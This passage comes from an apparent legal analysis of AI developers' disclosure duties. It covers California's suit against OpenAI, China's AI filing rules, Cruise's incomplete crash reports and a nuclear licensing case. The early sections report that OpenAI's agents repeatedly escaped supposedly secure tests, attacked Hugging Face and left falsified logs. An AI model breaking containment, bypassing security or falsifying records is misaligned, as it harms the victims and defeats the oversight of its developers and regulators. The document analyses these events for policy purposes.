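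Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. OpenAI's leadership had opposed that bill, but in August the company asked California to strengthen SB 53. It proposed that developers monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The passage Engadget quotes does not mention reporting to the state.

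Other laws led to little further disclosure. OpenAI reported the attack under the European rules, but New York's reporting duty had not yet taken effect. California's data-breach law requires an organisation that holds personal data to notify the people whose data an intruder takes, so it could apply to Hugging Face as the victim, but not to OpenAI as the source of the attack.

### The investigations

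State attorneys general began asking questions under consumer protection law, which lets them demand information without first showing that a company missed a filing. Alabama announced a subpoena about the attack on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). A coalition of 15 states also sought answers, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

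California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of OpenAI in early September. In 2025 he had cleared the company's restructuring under a binding agreement that included security commitments, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter relaying a Politico report. Bonta said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start".

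The California Attorney General served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September. His press release describes it as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving OpenAI and its models. The subpoena required OpenAI to provide information on a subject that incident reports under SB 53 had apparently not covered. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News that the company looked forward to providing information and had already strengthened its safeguards, notified affected organisations and published its findings.

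### California's lawsuit

Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco on 16 November, 47 days after serving the subpoena. Reuters describes it as the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks.

The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law, which covers conduct that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state asks the court to order safer testing, make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged practices, and impose a penalty of $2,500 on each defendant for each violation.

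SB 53 does not appear in the caption, the introduction or the press summaries of the claims. The state could still rely on it, because breaking another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. One allegation would fit SB 53 well, since the statute requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. According to Headwaters Wire, the complaint accuses OpenAI of failing to implement the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework. If that document counts as OpenAI's framework under SB 53, the failure could carry a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, 400 times the penalty the state is seeking from each defendant.

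Much of the case concerns what OpenAI told the public. California alleges that the company promised secure test environments and constant oversight while evidence was accumulating that its safeguards could not contain the models. The state claims that OpenAI misled people in statements it chose to make about its safety, so this argument does not require a duty to volunteer information.

### "Over 80 times"

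According to the complaint, OpenAI "recently admitted" to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. NPR reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. The state's press release gives the figure as "at least 80", and Bonta spoke of "80 known incidents".

The complaint's introduction paraphrases the admission, so it is unclear whether OpenAI used the words "lost control" or what it counted. IBTimes UK cautions that these are cases the company reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. The count might include cases in which an agent only got around a restriction, as well as the attack on Hugging Face.

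If a court treated each of 80 cases as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would come to $400,000. The court might instead count misleading statements, or the people they reached, and the total could then be much larger. An order controlling how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to a company of its size than a $400,000 penalty.

### The claim of obstruction and OpenAI's answer

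California also alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" the investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The state said it received public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). Bonta's office said that OpenAI had not answered its "detailed questions" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*).

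The state's two claims are compatible, because OpenAI could have given a total and withheld the information needed to assess individual cases. But a company may have legitimate reasons to redact documents, such as protecting the security of its victims, or to negotiate over a broad subpoena. Without the subpoena and the replies, nobody outside the dispute can judge how complete OpenAI's answers were.

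Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports, the stronger safeguards and the new framework for identifying misbehaving agents. He said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so.

This argument has some merit. OpenAI published far more about the Hugging Face attack than SB 53 appears to have required, and Anthropic and Meta have reported breakouts of their own. Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, but the state has sued only OpenAI. But publishing reports about one attack does not answer a subpoena about dozens of others, and Pusateri does not address the figure of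 80 in the quoted statements.

In a newsletter on 22 November, Bonta repeated his claim that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). No court has yet tested his allegations.

### What a duty to volunteer would have changed

A duty to volunteer material information would have changed fairly little in the case of the Hugging Face attack. The attack was plainly material, since it led several states to investigate, so OpenAI would have had to tell California about it even if it fitted none of SB 53's categories. But OpenAI announced the attack publicly within a day of identifying its agents, so California would mainly have learned the details sooner, such as the message boards and the falsified logs.

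The duty would have mattered more for the Australian data and the dozens of incidents that the public hadn't heard about. OpenAI would have had to report the Australian access as soon as it knew, without waiting for a journalist or a subpoena. It is less clear whether OpenAI would have had to report every loss of control. An agent that bypasses one paywall might not change any regulator's decision, but 80 escapes from supposedly secure tests very likely would, so a workable duty would have to cover patterns as well as single events.

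A disclosure duty would also have to specify who receives the information. The Australian government would not have learned from a report to California that someone had accessed its data. OpenAI says it notified affected organisations, but if a company were less forthcoming, victims would need a separate legal right to notice.

According to the complaint, OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. A duty to volunteer information could not have made OpenAI report the attack before it knew about it. If the law punished companies for not reporting known incidents but didn't require them to look for incidents, it could even discourage monitoring. OpenAI's proposed amendment addresses that weakness, and would work better combined with a duty to report what the monitoring finds.

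The lawsuit also shows why developers might stop disclosing voluntarily. NPR notes that California used OpenAI's own disclosures to build its case. A rival that had published nothing would have given the state less evidence. A disclosure duty that applied to every developer would reduce this disadvantage, although companies would still have reason to interpret the duty narrowly.

### The two problems under consumer law and a subpoena

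If the developer in Problem A answers a subpoena with the figure 9 × 10^25, the answer is false but innocent. The developer would invite an accusation of obstruction if it let the attorney general keep relying on that figure after someone found the missing stage.

Advertising the wrong figure could be riskier because California's Unfair Competition Law does not generally require intent to deceive and has no equivalent of SB 53's good-faith exception. The developer could cite *Cel-Tech Communications v. Los Angeles Cellular Telephone* (1999), in which the state's Supreme Court held that plaintiffs cannot use the law against conduct that the legislature has clearly permitted. A court would then have to decide whether excusing a reasonable mistake under SB 53 amounts to permitting it.

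In Problem B, a developer that receives a subpoena for all alarming test results must produce the result or ask a court to narrow the request. Before then, if the developer has advertised its testing as safe and closely supervised, and the result shows otherwise, the state could bring the same kind of claim that it has brought against OpenAI. If the developer has made no such promise and no form covers the result, consumer law probably doesn't require it to disclose the result.

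## China: filings that can be revoked for concealment

China decides which AI services must file based on who can use them and how they might affect public opinion. It does not set a training-compute threshold. A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public may need to make two filings with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, one for the algorithm and one for the generative AI service. Officials call both filings *bei'an*, which roughly means "putting on record."

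### The algorithm filing

The CAC and three other agencies issued provisions on recommendation algorithms that took effect on 1 March 2022. The provisions also cover algorithms that generate content. The official Chinese text requires a provider to file if its service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", a phrase broad enough to include most public chatbots. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), by the law firm Han Kun, notes that separate rules on synthetic media extend this duty to companies that supply the underlying technology.

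The provider has 10 working days from launch to submit its name, the type of service and algorithm, the field of application, a self-assessment report and the information it plans to publish. Guangzhou's filing guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, lists four main documents, including a written undertaking and an account of how the company manages algorithm security.

If the documents are complete, the regulator must accept the filing within 30 working days and publish a filing number. Under the provisions, acceptance does not depend on whether the self-assessment is correct. Since the service may already be running by then, the filing serves mostly as a notice.

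### The generative AI filing

The second filing comes from the interim measures on generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023. Article 17 requires providers of services that could influence public opinion to carry out a security assessment and complete the algorithm filing, as Han Kun's *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023) explains. In practice, the CAC has developed a separate, more demanding procedure for generative AI. According to the Guangzhou guide, the company applies to the provincial internet office, which passes the application to the CAC.

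The filing typically describes where the model came from, its training data, its capabilities and its safeguards, according to Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？*. The tests come from TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024. Under it, a provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, such as content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination and infringement of other people's rights, and tests the model on at least 1,000 of them. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

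Two smaller question banks test refusals. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer, so a provider can't pass by making it refuse everything. The provider must also keep records of its data sources and reject any source in which more than 5% of the sampled content is illegal or harmful. A national standard on the same subject took effect on 1 November 2025.

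The provider writes its own question bank, so it could choose easy questions. But the Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials from the CAC's local offices also questioned models directly and reviewed training data. This lets the Chinese regulator check a company's account in a way that California and New York cannot.

An app that only calls a model already on file needs just a local registration. According to Mondaq, tools a company restricts to its own staff generally fall outside the interim measures because the public cannot use them.

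### A permission in all but name

China's Administrative Licensing Law of 2003 defines a licence as permission to carry out a specific activity, which an authority grants after reviewing an application. Wang Youhai (2023), in *行政备案的实践类型与法治化路径*, argues that a filing, by contrast, should give regulators information without barring anyone from the activity, and lists "filing-style licensing" among the abuses found in practice.

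The generative AI filing looks much like this kind of disguised licence. Officials review the substance of the application, and Mondaq describes the procedure as a step before regular operation. New York's registration, by contrast, does not need an official's approval. App stores in China also enforce official requirements. In July 2023 a leading store removed nearly 100 apps related to ChatGPT, telling their developers that they lacked the permits needed to operate in China. Huawei has since added a check for generative AI filings to its store, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】內地整治AI應用亂象行動首階段處置逾1.4萬款違規AI產品*.

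The regulator has a legal reason to avoid the word "licence". The Licensing Law does not let ministries create new licences through their own rules, and both the 2022 provisions and the 2023 measures are ministry rules. Academics disagree about how to classify even the lighter algorithm filing. Liu Tianlong (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, wants the law to treat it as a factual act of record-keeping. *生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索* (2025) proposes that the authority receive the documents and check whether they meet the procedural requirements. The classification matters because a company whose filing is refused or undone may not be able to rely on the protections that the Licensing Law gives licence holders.

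### Filed services and recent rule changes

The CAC publishes running totals for both procedures. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the figures for the end of 2025, and the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) gives the latest.

| Date | Services filed nationally | Apps and functions registered locally |
|---|---|---|
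| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Companies completed 497 national filings in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en el país* (2026) cautions that these figures are not counts of models or companies.

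The system is also spreading to new kinds of product. Measures on services that imitate human interaction took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Han Kun (2026). The latest CAC notice includes one such service and three that run on mobile phones, after seven of the latter in July. The same month, China's planning agency called for faster work on a general AI law, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026).

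China tightened its incident reporting in September 2025. Under new CAC rules, ordinary network operators must report a cybersecurity incident of the "relatively major" grade or above to the provincial regulator within four hours of learning of it. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* also describes a practice guide under which generative AI providers should report certain serious incidents immediately, such as large data leaks and serious violations of core socialist values. New York's 72-hour deadline is much longer, but it applies to catastrophic risk, whereas the Chinese guide largely covers content and data.

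### What Article 33 covers

Under Article 33 of the 2022 provisions, the regulator must revoke any filing that a provider obtained through "hiding relevant circumstances, providing false materials or other improper means", and issue a warning or public criticism. In serious cases it also orders the provider to suspend information updates and fines it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000). The fine is tiny for a large developer, but a developer that loses its filing could also lose access to the app stores.

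The main English translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022), confirms the rule but uses "cancel" both for revoking a filing obtained improperly and for removing one when a service closes. The Chinese text uses *chexiao* for the first and *zhuxiao* for the second. The translation also includes the words "when reporting for filing", which are not in the final Chinese text and may be left over from the earlier draft on which the translation was based.

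Chinese lawyers generally use *chexiao* for undoing a decision that was defective from the start, often with retroactive effect. The term is therefore closer to avoidance than "revoke" suggests, though Article 33 does not specify when the filing loses its effect.

It is less certain that Article 33 covers the generative AI filing. Article 17 of the 2023 measures requires providers to follow the 2022 provisions when they file, change or deregister, but does not mention revocation. The CAC could argue that the power to revoke comes with the filing procedure. If that argument failed, the CAC could still order a provider to suspend service for a serious breach of the 2023 measures, so it may not need Article 33.

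### Honest mistakes

Article 33 does not contain the word "knowingly", but concealment implies some awareness, because nobody can hide a fact without knowing it. Whether "false materials" also requires awareness is less clear, because a document can be false by accident. The phrase "or other improper means" suggests that the drafters saw both concealment and false materials as misconduct, and the provider must have obtained the filing *through* such means. The better reading is that an innocent error is not grounds for revocation. Carelessness probably isn't either, although an official might infer concealment from an error that the provider could hardly have missed.

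China's Administrative Penalty Law contains a second defence. Since 2021 it has barred penalties when a party has enough evidence to prove that it was not at fault, unless another law or regulation provides otherwise. This resembles the European rule on fines, except that the company bears the burden of proof. The defence would cover the warning and the fine, but it might not prevent revocation of the filing, because revoking a decision based on false information is arguably a correction and not a penalty.

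Under Article 69 of the Administrative Licensing Law, an authority must revoke a licence obtained by deception, bribery or other improper means, and the law does not protect the holder's gains from it. If the applicant used no improper means but did not qualify, the authority may revoke the licence but must compensate the holder for damage to its lawful interests. In either case, the authority must not revoke the licence if doing so could seriously harm the public interest.

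Article 33 matches the licensing rules only in covering dishonest applicants. It doesn't cover honest filings that officials should have rejected, and it has no public-interest exception. It is also milder, because it sets no waiting period. An applicant that obtains a licence affecting public safety by deception can't apply for it again for three years, but under Article 33 a provider could apparently refile with accurate documents straight away.

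### Reporting changes

A provider must report a change to its filed information within 10 working days. If it closes the service, it has 20 working days to deregister. The regulator can issue a warning and order a correction if the provider misses either deadline. If the provider refuses to comply or the breach is serious, the regulator can fine it on the same scale as under Article 33.

The CAC's notice for September and October 2026 records only one change to a generative AI filing. That is very few for more than 1,100 services whose developers often update their models. Companies may be failing to report changes, or the CAC may not treat an ordinary model update as a change to the filing.

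The deadline also doesn't clearly apply to errors in the original filing. If a figure was wrong from the start, discovering the error doesn't change the facts, so a literal reader could conclude that the provider has nothing to report. A sensible regulator would still expect a correction. But failing to report the error after discovering it doesn't clearly fall under Article 33 either, because the provider obtained its filing before it knew of the error.

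### Enforcement

There appears to be no public report of the CAC revoking an AI filing because it contained false information. The CAC may deal with such cases privately, so the lack of reports does not show that it never uses the power.

China's public enforcement has concentrated on services that never filed. The CAC began a four-month campaign against AI abuses in April 2026, and failure to file or register a model was first on its list of targets, according to HK01's *網信辦開展為期4個月專項行動 重點整治AI應用亂象 嚴打假信息*. The first phase dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, though this figure covers every type of violation. Mondaq describes an inspection in which a company had assumed it could launch an app without filing because the underlying model was already on file. Local officials disagreed and required the company to correct the problem.

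### A forgotten training stage and a hidden result

The mistake in Problem A does not affect whether a developer must file in China, because neither filing requirement depends on training compute. If the developer put the wrong total in its documents, the regulator would presumably have accepted the filing with the correct total too, so it would be hard to claim that the developer obtained the filing through the error.

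Forgetting the reinforcement-learning stage could matter more for a company that builds on another developer's model. Such a company needs only a local registration if it calls the filed model directly, but may need a full national filing if it has substantially retrained the model. Mondaq notes that the public rules set no numerical threshold for fine-tuning, and suggests checking whether the model's parameters and capabilities have changed. A company that forgot the stage could therefore choose the wrong procedure in good faith. It could avoid a fine by proving that it took care, but it would still have to go through the national review.

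For Problem B, suppose the developer finds that its model is unexpectedly good at hacking. The 31 risks mostly concern content, so the required questions might never reveal this. But Article 33 does not limit "relevant circumstances" to facts a form requests. A developer that knowingly omitted the result from its self-assessment would risk losing its filing even if every sentence in the report was true. This goes further than California's ban on misleading statements and comes close to a duty to volunteer information. A developer could argue that "relevant" means relevant to the listed contents of the filing, and no published decision seems to settle this.

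The developer has to report a result that arrives after the filing only if it changes the filed information. That information includes the self-assessment, so a result that contradicts it arguably triggers the 10-day deadline. Inspectors can also demand technical and data support at any time. A developer that keeps the model in-house doesn't need to file.

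## Cruise in 2023: a driverless-car permit suspended after an incomplete account

No Chinese regulator has publicly revoked an AI filing over false information, but on 24 October 2023 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended two driverless-car permits partly for that reason. The permits belonged to Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors (GM). The DMV objected to how one of Cruise's cars had behaved in an accident three weeks earlier, and to Cruise's failure to disclose the worst part of that accident.

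### The collision

At about 9:30 pm on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote the most detailed report on Cruise's response, and Cruise (2024) filed it with a state regulator. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. However, its clients were Cruise and GM, and it did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, points out that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits GM's entirely.

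### What Cruise told the press

Early news stories blamed the Cruise car for the whole accident. Cruise had a short video showing that the Nissan hit the woman first, and its executives concentrated on correcting the story. At 12:16 am the press team drafted a line telling reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". The team did not yet know that the car had dragged the woman.

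At 3:45 am an engineering director told colleagues on an internal channel that the car had moved again with the woman underneath. More than 100 people attended a 6 am meeting where this was discussed. At 6:45 am senior leaders considered correcting the company's public statement but decided not to. According to one person Quinn Emanuel interviewed, they thought they would lose credibility if they edited it.

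Cruise's press staff kept giving reporters the "complete stop" line well into the afternoon and did not remove it from their script until 13 October. When a Forbes reporter asked on 5 October whether the car had dragged the woman, Cruise chose not to answer.

### What Cruise showed officials

Cruise contacted the authorities within hours of the accident and briefed several of them on 3 October. Its staff planned to play a 45-second, nine-camera video that included the dragging, and then take questions. They believed the video would need no explanation.

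Cruise first met with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency. While preparing, a deputy general counsel called the car's second movement the "Biggest issue candidly", and the team drafted an answer in case officials asked about it. During the meeting, the video kept freezing. The employee playing it paused it after the impact to take questions and did not restart it, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging.

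Someone remarked that the last thing you would want to do is move a car with a pedestrian underneath, though witnesses disagree about who said it first. The remark probably referred to the rescue, but it could have led officials to think the car had never moved.

Cruise then briefed the DMV at 11:30 am. Most of the Cruise staff who remembered which video they had shown said it was the full one. The DMV maintains that the footage ended when the car first stopped, and one Cruise employee agreed. A forensic check of the computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel thinks Cruise probably played the full video over a bad connection, but considers the dispute irrelevant because nobody described the dragging to the DMV. Some employees recalled, mostly at second hand, that a colleague was relieved the officials hadn't asked.

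The video played properly only at the last meeting, with San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials. They asked to see it again as many as half a dozen times. When they asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath, Cruise confirmed that it was.

| Audience | What Cruise presented on 3 October | When it provided or showed the full video |
|---|---|---|
| Press | The "complete stop" line and a clip without the dragging | Never |
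| NHTSA | A spoken summary and an interrupted video | 3 October, after the meeting |
| DMV | A spoken summary and a video whose content is in dispute | 13 October, if not at the meeting |
| City transport, police and fire officials | The full video, with answers to their questions | 3 October |
| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid rides | A phone call that did not mention the dragging | 19 October |

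### The written reports

NHTSA requires companies to report crashes like this one within a day and again on the tenth day. The agency asks for a written description of "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details" on the form.

A Cruise paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the first report, which ended at the collision. His draft went to three colleagues senior to him, including the deputy general counsel, who had said that morning that the car's movement after the collision was the biggest issue. They edited the wording, but nobody discussed adding the dragging.

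For the second report, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there were any updates on the incident, and in particular any news of the pedestrian. One answered "Unfortunately no", meaning only that he had no news of her condition. The paralegal thought he was answering both questions and reported that there were no updates. Cruise first described the dragging in a report on 3 November, after GM urged it to.

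### The two grounds for suspension

The California DMV issued a separate order for each permit. Its *Order of Suspension* (2023) for the deployment permit, which covered commercial driverless service, gave two grounds. The first was that the cars were "not safe for the public's operation", because pulling over with a pedestrian underneath increased the risk of further injury. This ground did not depend on how Cruise described the accident.

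The second ground concerned Cruise's account of the accident. The regulation allows the DMV to suspend a permit if a manufacturer has "misrepresented any information related to safety of the autonomous technology of its vehicles". The DMV found that Cruise had failed to disclose the pullover at the meeting, and that this "omission" made it harder to evaluate the cars effectively and promptly. The DMV did not identify a false statement, so on its reading a company can misrepresent an accident by leaving out part of it.

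The other *Order of Suspension* (2023), for the driverless testing permit, cited a more broadly worded rule. That rule covers "any act or omission" that makes testing an unreasonable risk to the public, so the DMV did not need to treat silence as misrepresentation.

Because the DMV also cited safety grounds, it is impossible to tell whether it would have suspended the permits over the meeting alone. But the day before the orders, a political consultant told Cruise that the DMV was angry because it believed it had not seen the full video. The regulation lists misrepresentation separately from unsafe performance, so the DMV could apparently suspend a company's permits for a misleading account even if its cars were safe.

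The suspensions took effect immediately, and requesting a hearing would not have delayed them. Before resuming driverless operations, Cruise had to show that it had corrected the deficiencies, and the DMV also asked it to explain why it had not initially shared complete data. The suspensions had no fixed end date, according to the *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, and Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver. Because the DMV suspended the permits rather than voiding them retroactively, Cruise's earlier driverless trips remained legally authorized.

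### The penalties

Cruise later agreed to pay three authorities a total of $2,112,500.

The smallest payment went to the CPUC. The commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) ordered Cruise to explain why it should not face sanctions for incomplete information and misleading public comments. According to Lincoln Daily News' *California regulator to hold hearing on GM self-driving unit Cruise*, the commission accused Cruise of misleading an analyst "through omission" in the phone call on 3 October. Cruise said that its employee had offered to show the analyst the video, but the analyst did not remember an offer.

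Cruise offered $75,000 to settle. A CPUC judge asked why it should not pay $112,500, a fine of $7,500 under section 5378(b) of the Public Utilities Code for each of the 15 days the commission lacked the full details. Cruise raised its offer, and the commission approved the settlement in June 2024, according to Claims Journal (2024). Cruise also agreed to send the commission collision reports. Its permit to carry passengers stayed suspended, as NBC Bay Area's *CPUC orders Cruise to pay $112,500 in penalties* reported.

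On 5 October the CPUC sent Cruise a formal request for information about the accident, due by 19 October, and Cruise replied on the deadline. Most of the 15 days therefore fell within the time the commission had allowed. A company that has given an incomplete account apparently must complete it without waiting for the deadline on the next formal request.

Cruise paid NHTSA $1.5 million under a *Consent Order* of September 2024. The agency said Cruise's first two reports left out material information that the company already had. Under federal vehicle-safety law, anyone who violates a reporting order can face a civil penalty, and each day counts as a separate violation. Cruise also reviewed its past reports and added details about the driving system to four others, all on low-speed crashes without severe injuries. For at least two years, it had to report regularly on its operations, software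 updates and traffic violations.

The third payment, a $500,000 criminal fine, settled a charge that Cruise had given NHTSA a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The U.S. Attorney's Office announced a deferred prosecution agreement in November 2024 in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise accepted responsibility for the charge, and the office could prosecute the company if it broke the agreement within three years.

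This is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion ten months earlier that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. The firm blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude. Prosecutors had to consider an intention to influence an investigation, which is slightly different, and they could also investigate further. But a company may have good reasons to settle a charge it could have fought, so the agreement doesn't establish what individual employees intended.

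### The investors' lawsuit

Investors sued GM, Cruise and several executives in December 2023. In March 2025 a federal court in Michigan dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed, according to Pao and colleagues. The court compared Cruise's public suggestion that the car had stopped on impact with the record that its duties to regulators had created. It found that the gaps adequately supported the investors' allegations that the company's statements were false and that it had the necessary guilty knowledge, though the investors still had to prove them.

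The court also found the description of Cruise's cars as "fully driverless" too loose to support a legal claim, because investors would have understood only that no safety driver was in the car. But an industry standard defines "Level 4" autonomy, so the court could test the company's use of that term against the definition. AI developers face the same risk when they use terms that statutes define. If a company tells investors it has had no "critical safety incidents," they can check that statement against the definition in California's SB 53.

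### Half-truths, and evidence without explanation

The "complete stop" line was close to literally true. In its suspension order, the California DMV also wrote that the car "came to a complete stop", but then described what happened next. Cruise left that out, so its line was a half-truth. The omission was an honest mistake at 12:16 am, but by about 7 am the company's leaders knew what had happened after the stop.

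Cruise's first report to NHTSA was a half-truth for the same reason, and it also left a question on the form unanswered. In the second report, Cruise went further and stated that there were no updates.

The DMV meeting is harder to classify because the answer depends on what officials saw. If the footage ended at the first stop, Cruise gave them a half-truth. If the whole video played clearly, Cruise did show them the dragging, and the question is whether that was enough. But at 8:28 that morning, Cruise had also emailed the DMV's director a summary that left out the dragging, and that email was a half-truth regardless of what officials saw in the video.

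Cruise chose to describe the accident each time, so none of these was a pure omission. It believed that the DMV's accident form, which includes a written narrative, was required only for cars operating under a testing permit, and this car was operating under a deployment permit. If Cruise was right and had not contacted the DMV at all, the department would have found it harder to call its silence a misrepresentation. A narrow rule against misrepresentation can therefore discourage companies from volunteering a briefing, though a company that stayed silent after a serious accident would still risk suspension on safety grounds.

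Cruise's best defence of its approach is the meeting with city officials, who noticed the movement in the video and asked about it. Two Cruise employees seeing the video for the first time also noticed it, and one compared the moment to a "jolt of lightning". A video can also be more reliable than a company's summary, because the company has less opportunity to choose flattering words.

But the approach failed even within Cruise, where a vice-president who showed the video to the mayor's office that morning said she had not noticed the dragging. Cruise staff said some officials at the DMV meeting were too shocked to keep watching. Cruise knew which few seconds mattered most and had prepared answers about them, so it could easily have pointed them out. A California Highway Patrol official later told Cruise that it had an "affirmative duty" to tell officials things they hadn't asked about.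 Quinn Emanuel agreed that staff "should have volunteered it, and not sat silently".

NHTSA's position is clearer because it had a written requirement. Cruise sent the agency the full video at 1:40 pm on 3 October and filed the incomplete report at 2:37 pm, but NHTSA still treated the report as a violation. Giving a regulator raw evidence does not replace a description that its form asks for.

No court has decided whether showing the DMV a complete video would have satisfied the rule on misrepresentation. The payments were settlements, and the DMV based the suspension on its own reading of its regulation. Still, the case supports a practical rule that a company describing an incident to a regulator should state in words the most serious fact it knows.

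### An AI developer under the same rules

Cruise's statement to the press resembles the compute total in Problem A, which stops being an innocent error once someone finds the missing training stage. NHTSA's rules also set a deadline for corrections, while SB 53 does not. A company that receives material new information must update its NHTSA report by the 15th of the following month. Under the same rule, a developer that found the missing stage on 20 March would have until 15 April.

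As in the Facebook case, the developer could find it hard to prove that its error was innocent if other employees knew the facts. Cruise's paralegal filed both reports without knowing about the dragging, but NHTSA treated Cruise as aware because others at the company knew. If a regulator accepted that the error was innocent, the developer would lack the intent required for the criminal charge but could still face a civil penalty under a rule that does not mention fault.

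It is less certain whether the developer could lose a permit. The DMV's rule on misrepresentation doesn't contain the word "knowingly", but Cruise's staff knew about the dragging before the meeting, so the case doesn't settle how the rule treats innocent errors. The developer could also argue that a compute total is not information about safety, but that argument would be weak if the legislature had chosen the threshold as a proxy for danger.

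In Problem B, a developer that says nothing about its tests has not clearly misrepresented anything. But if it briefs the regulator on the model's performance and leaves out the alarming result, it is in much the same position as Cruise. It would also be unwise to hand over 10,000 pages of test logs and leave officials to find the result, especially if its staff had already prepared an answer in case they did.

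A rule like the one for Cruise's testing permit could go further, because it covers any omission that makes the activity an unreasonable risk to the public. If an AI permit used the same wording, a regulator could suspend the permit of a developer that said nothing at all about a sufficiently dangerous result. This would still not be a general duty to volunteer information, because the developer could withhold a material result that did not make the model's use unreasonably risky.

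## Nuclear regulation: honest errors in licence applications and material declarations

Cruise's staff knew what their car had done, so California's DMV never had to decide whether a company can lose a permit over an innocent omission. American nuclear regulators faced that question in the 1970s, after a power company failed to report a geological fault at its reactor site. Their answer led to a rule that requires reactor owners to report important safety information without being asked. International nuclear inspectors face a similar problem with governments' declarations of nuclear material, and some researchers want to apply the inspectors' methods to AI chips.

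### The fault at North Anna

The Virginia Electric and Power Company (VEPCO) planned four reactors at North Anna. In 1970 a local geology professor told the company's site engineer that serious faulting was evident there, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *VEPCO at Fault* (1975). The engineer did not understand what this meant and did not tell his superiors. VEPCO also kept reports by its geology consultant from the regulator, and twice failed to present evidence of suspected faulting at its construction permit hearings.

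On 30 April 1973 VEPCO filed a safety report stating that "faulting of rock at this site is neither known nor is it suspected". The company had begun its own study of the fault about a week earlier. That August a citizens' group, the North Anna Environmental Coalition, accused VEPCO of having known about the fault for three years. Investigators confirmed that the fault ran through the excavations for all four reactors.

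In 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission, the predecessor of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), decided that the fault the company had omitted was inactive and no threat to safety. A federal appeals court later upheld that finding. According to the digest of its decision in the Environmental Law Reporter (1976), rock studies had proved the point beyond reasonable doubt.

### Why innocence was no defence

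Section 186 of the Atomic Energy Act allows the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revoke a licence for "any material false statement" in the application. Virginia Electric and Power Company argued that it had believed its statements and had not meant to mislead. The Commission accepted this but still penalised the company. The Fourth Circuit affirmed the penalty in *Virginia Electric and Power Company v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978), a short opinion that largely adopts the Commission's reasons.

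The first reason concerns intent. The licensing board that originally heard the case conceded that a penalty may not deter an innocent act, but thought it could make companies work harder to gather accurate information. The board also treated VEPCO as knowing whatever its employees had learned. Otherwise a company could escape responsibility whenever employees failed to pass bad news to their superiors.

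The Commission also held that a company can make a false statement by staying silent on "issues of major importance to licensing decisions". It argued that it could not do its job without full information. This is a very broad reading of the word "statement". The Supreme Court refused to read similar words so broadly in *Macquarie*, and a court today might be less willing than the Fourth Circuit to let a statute's purpose override its wording.

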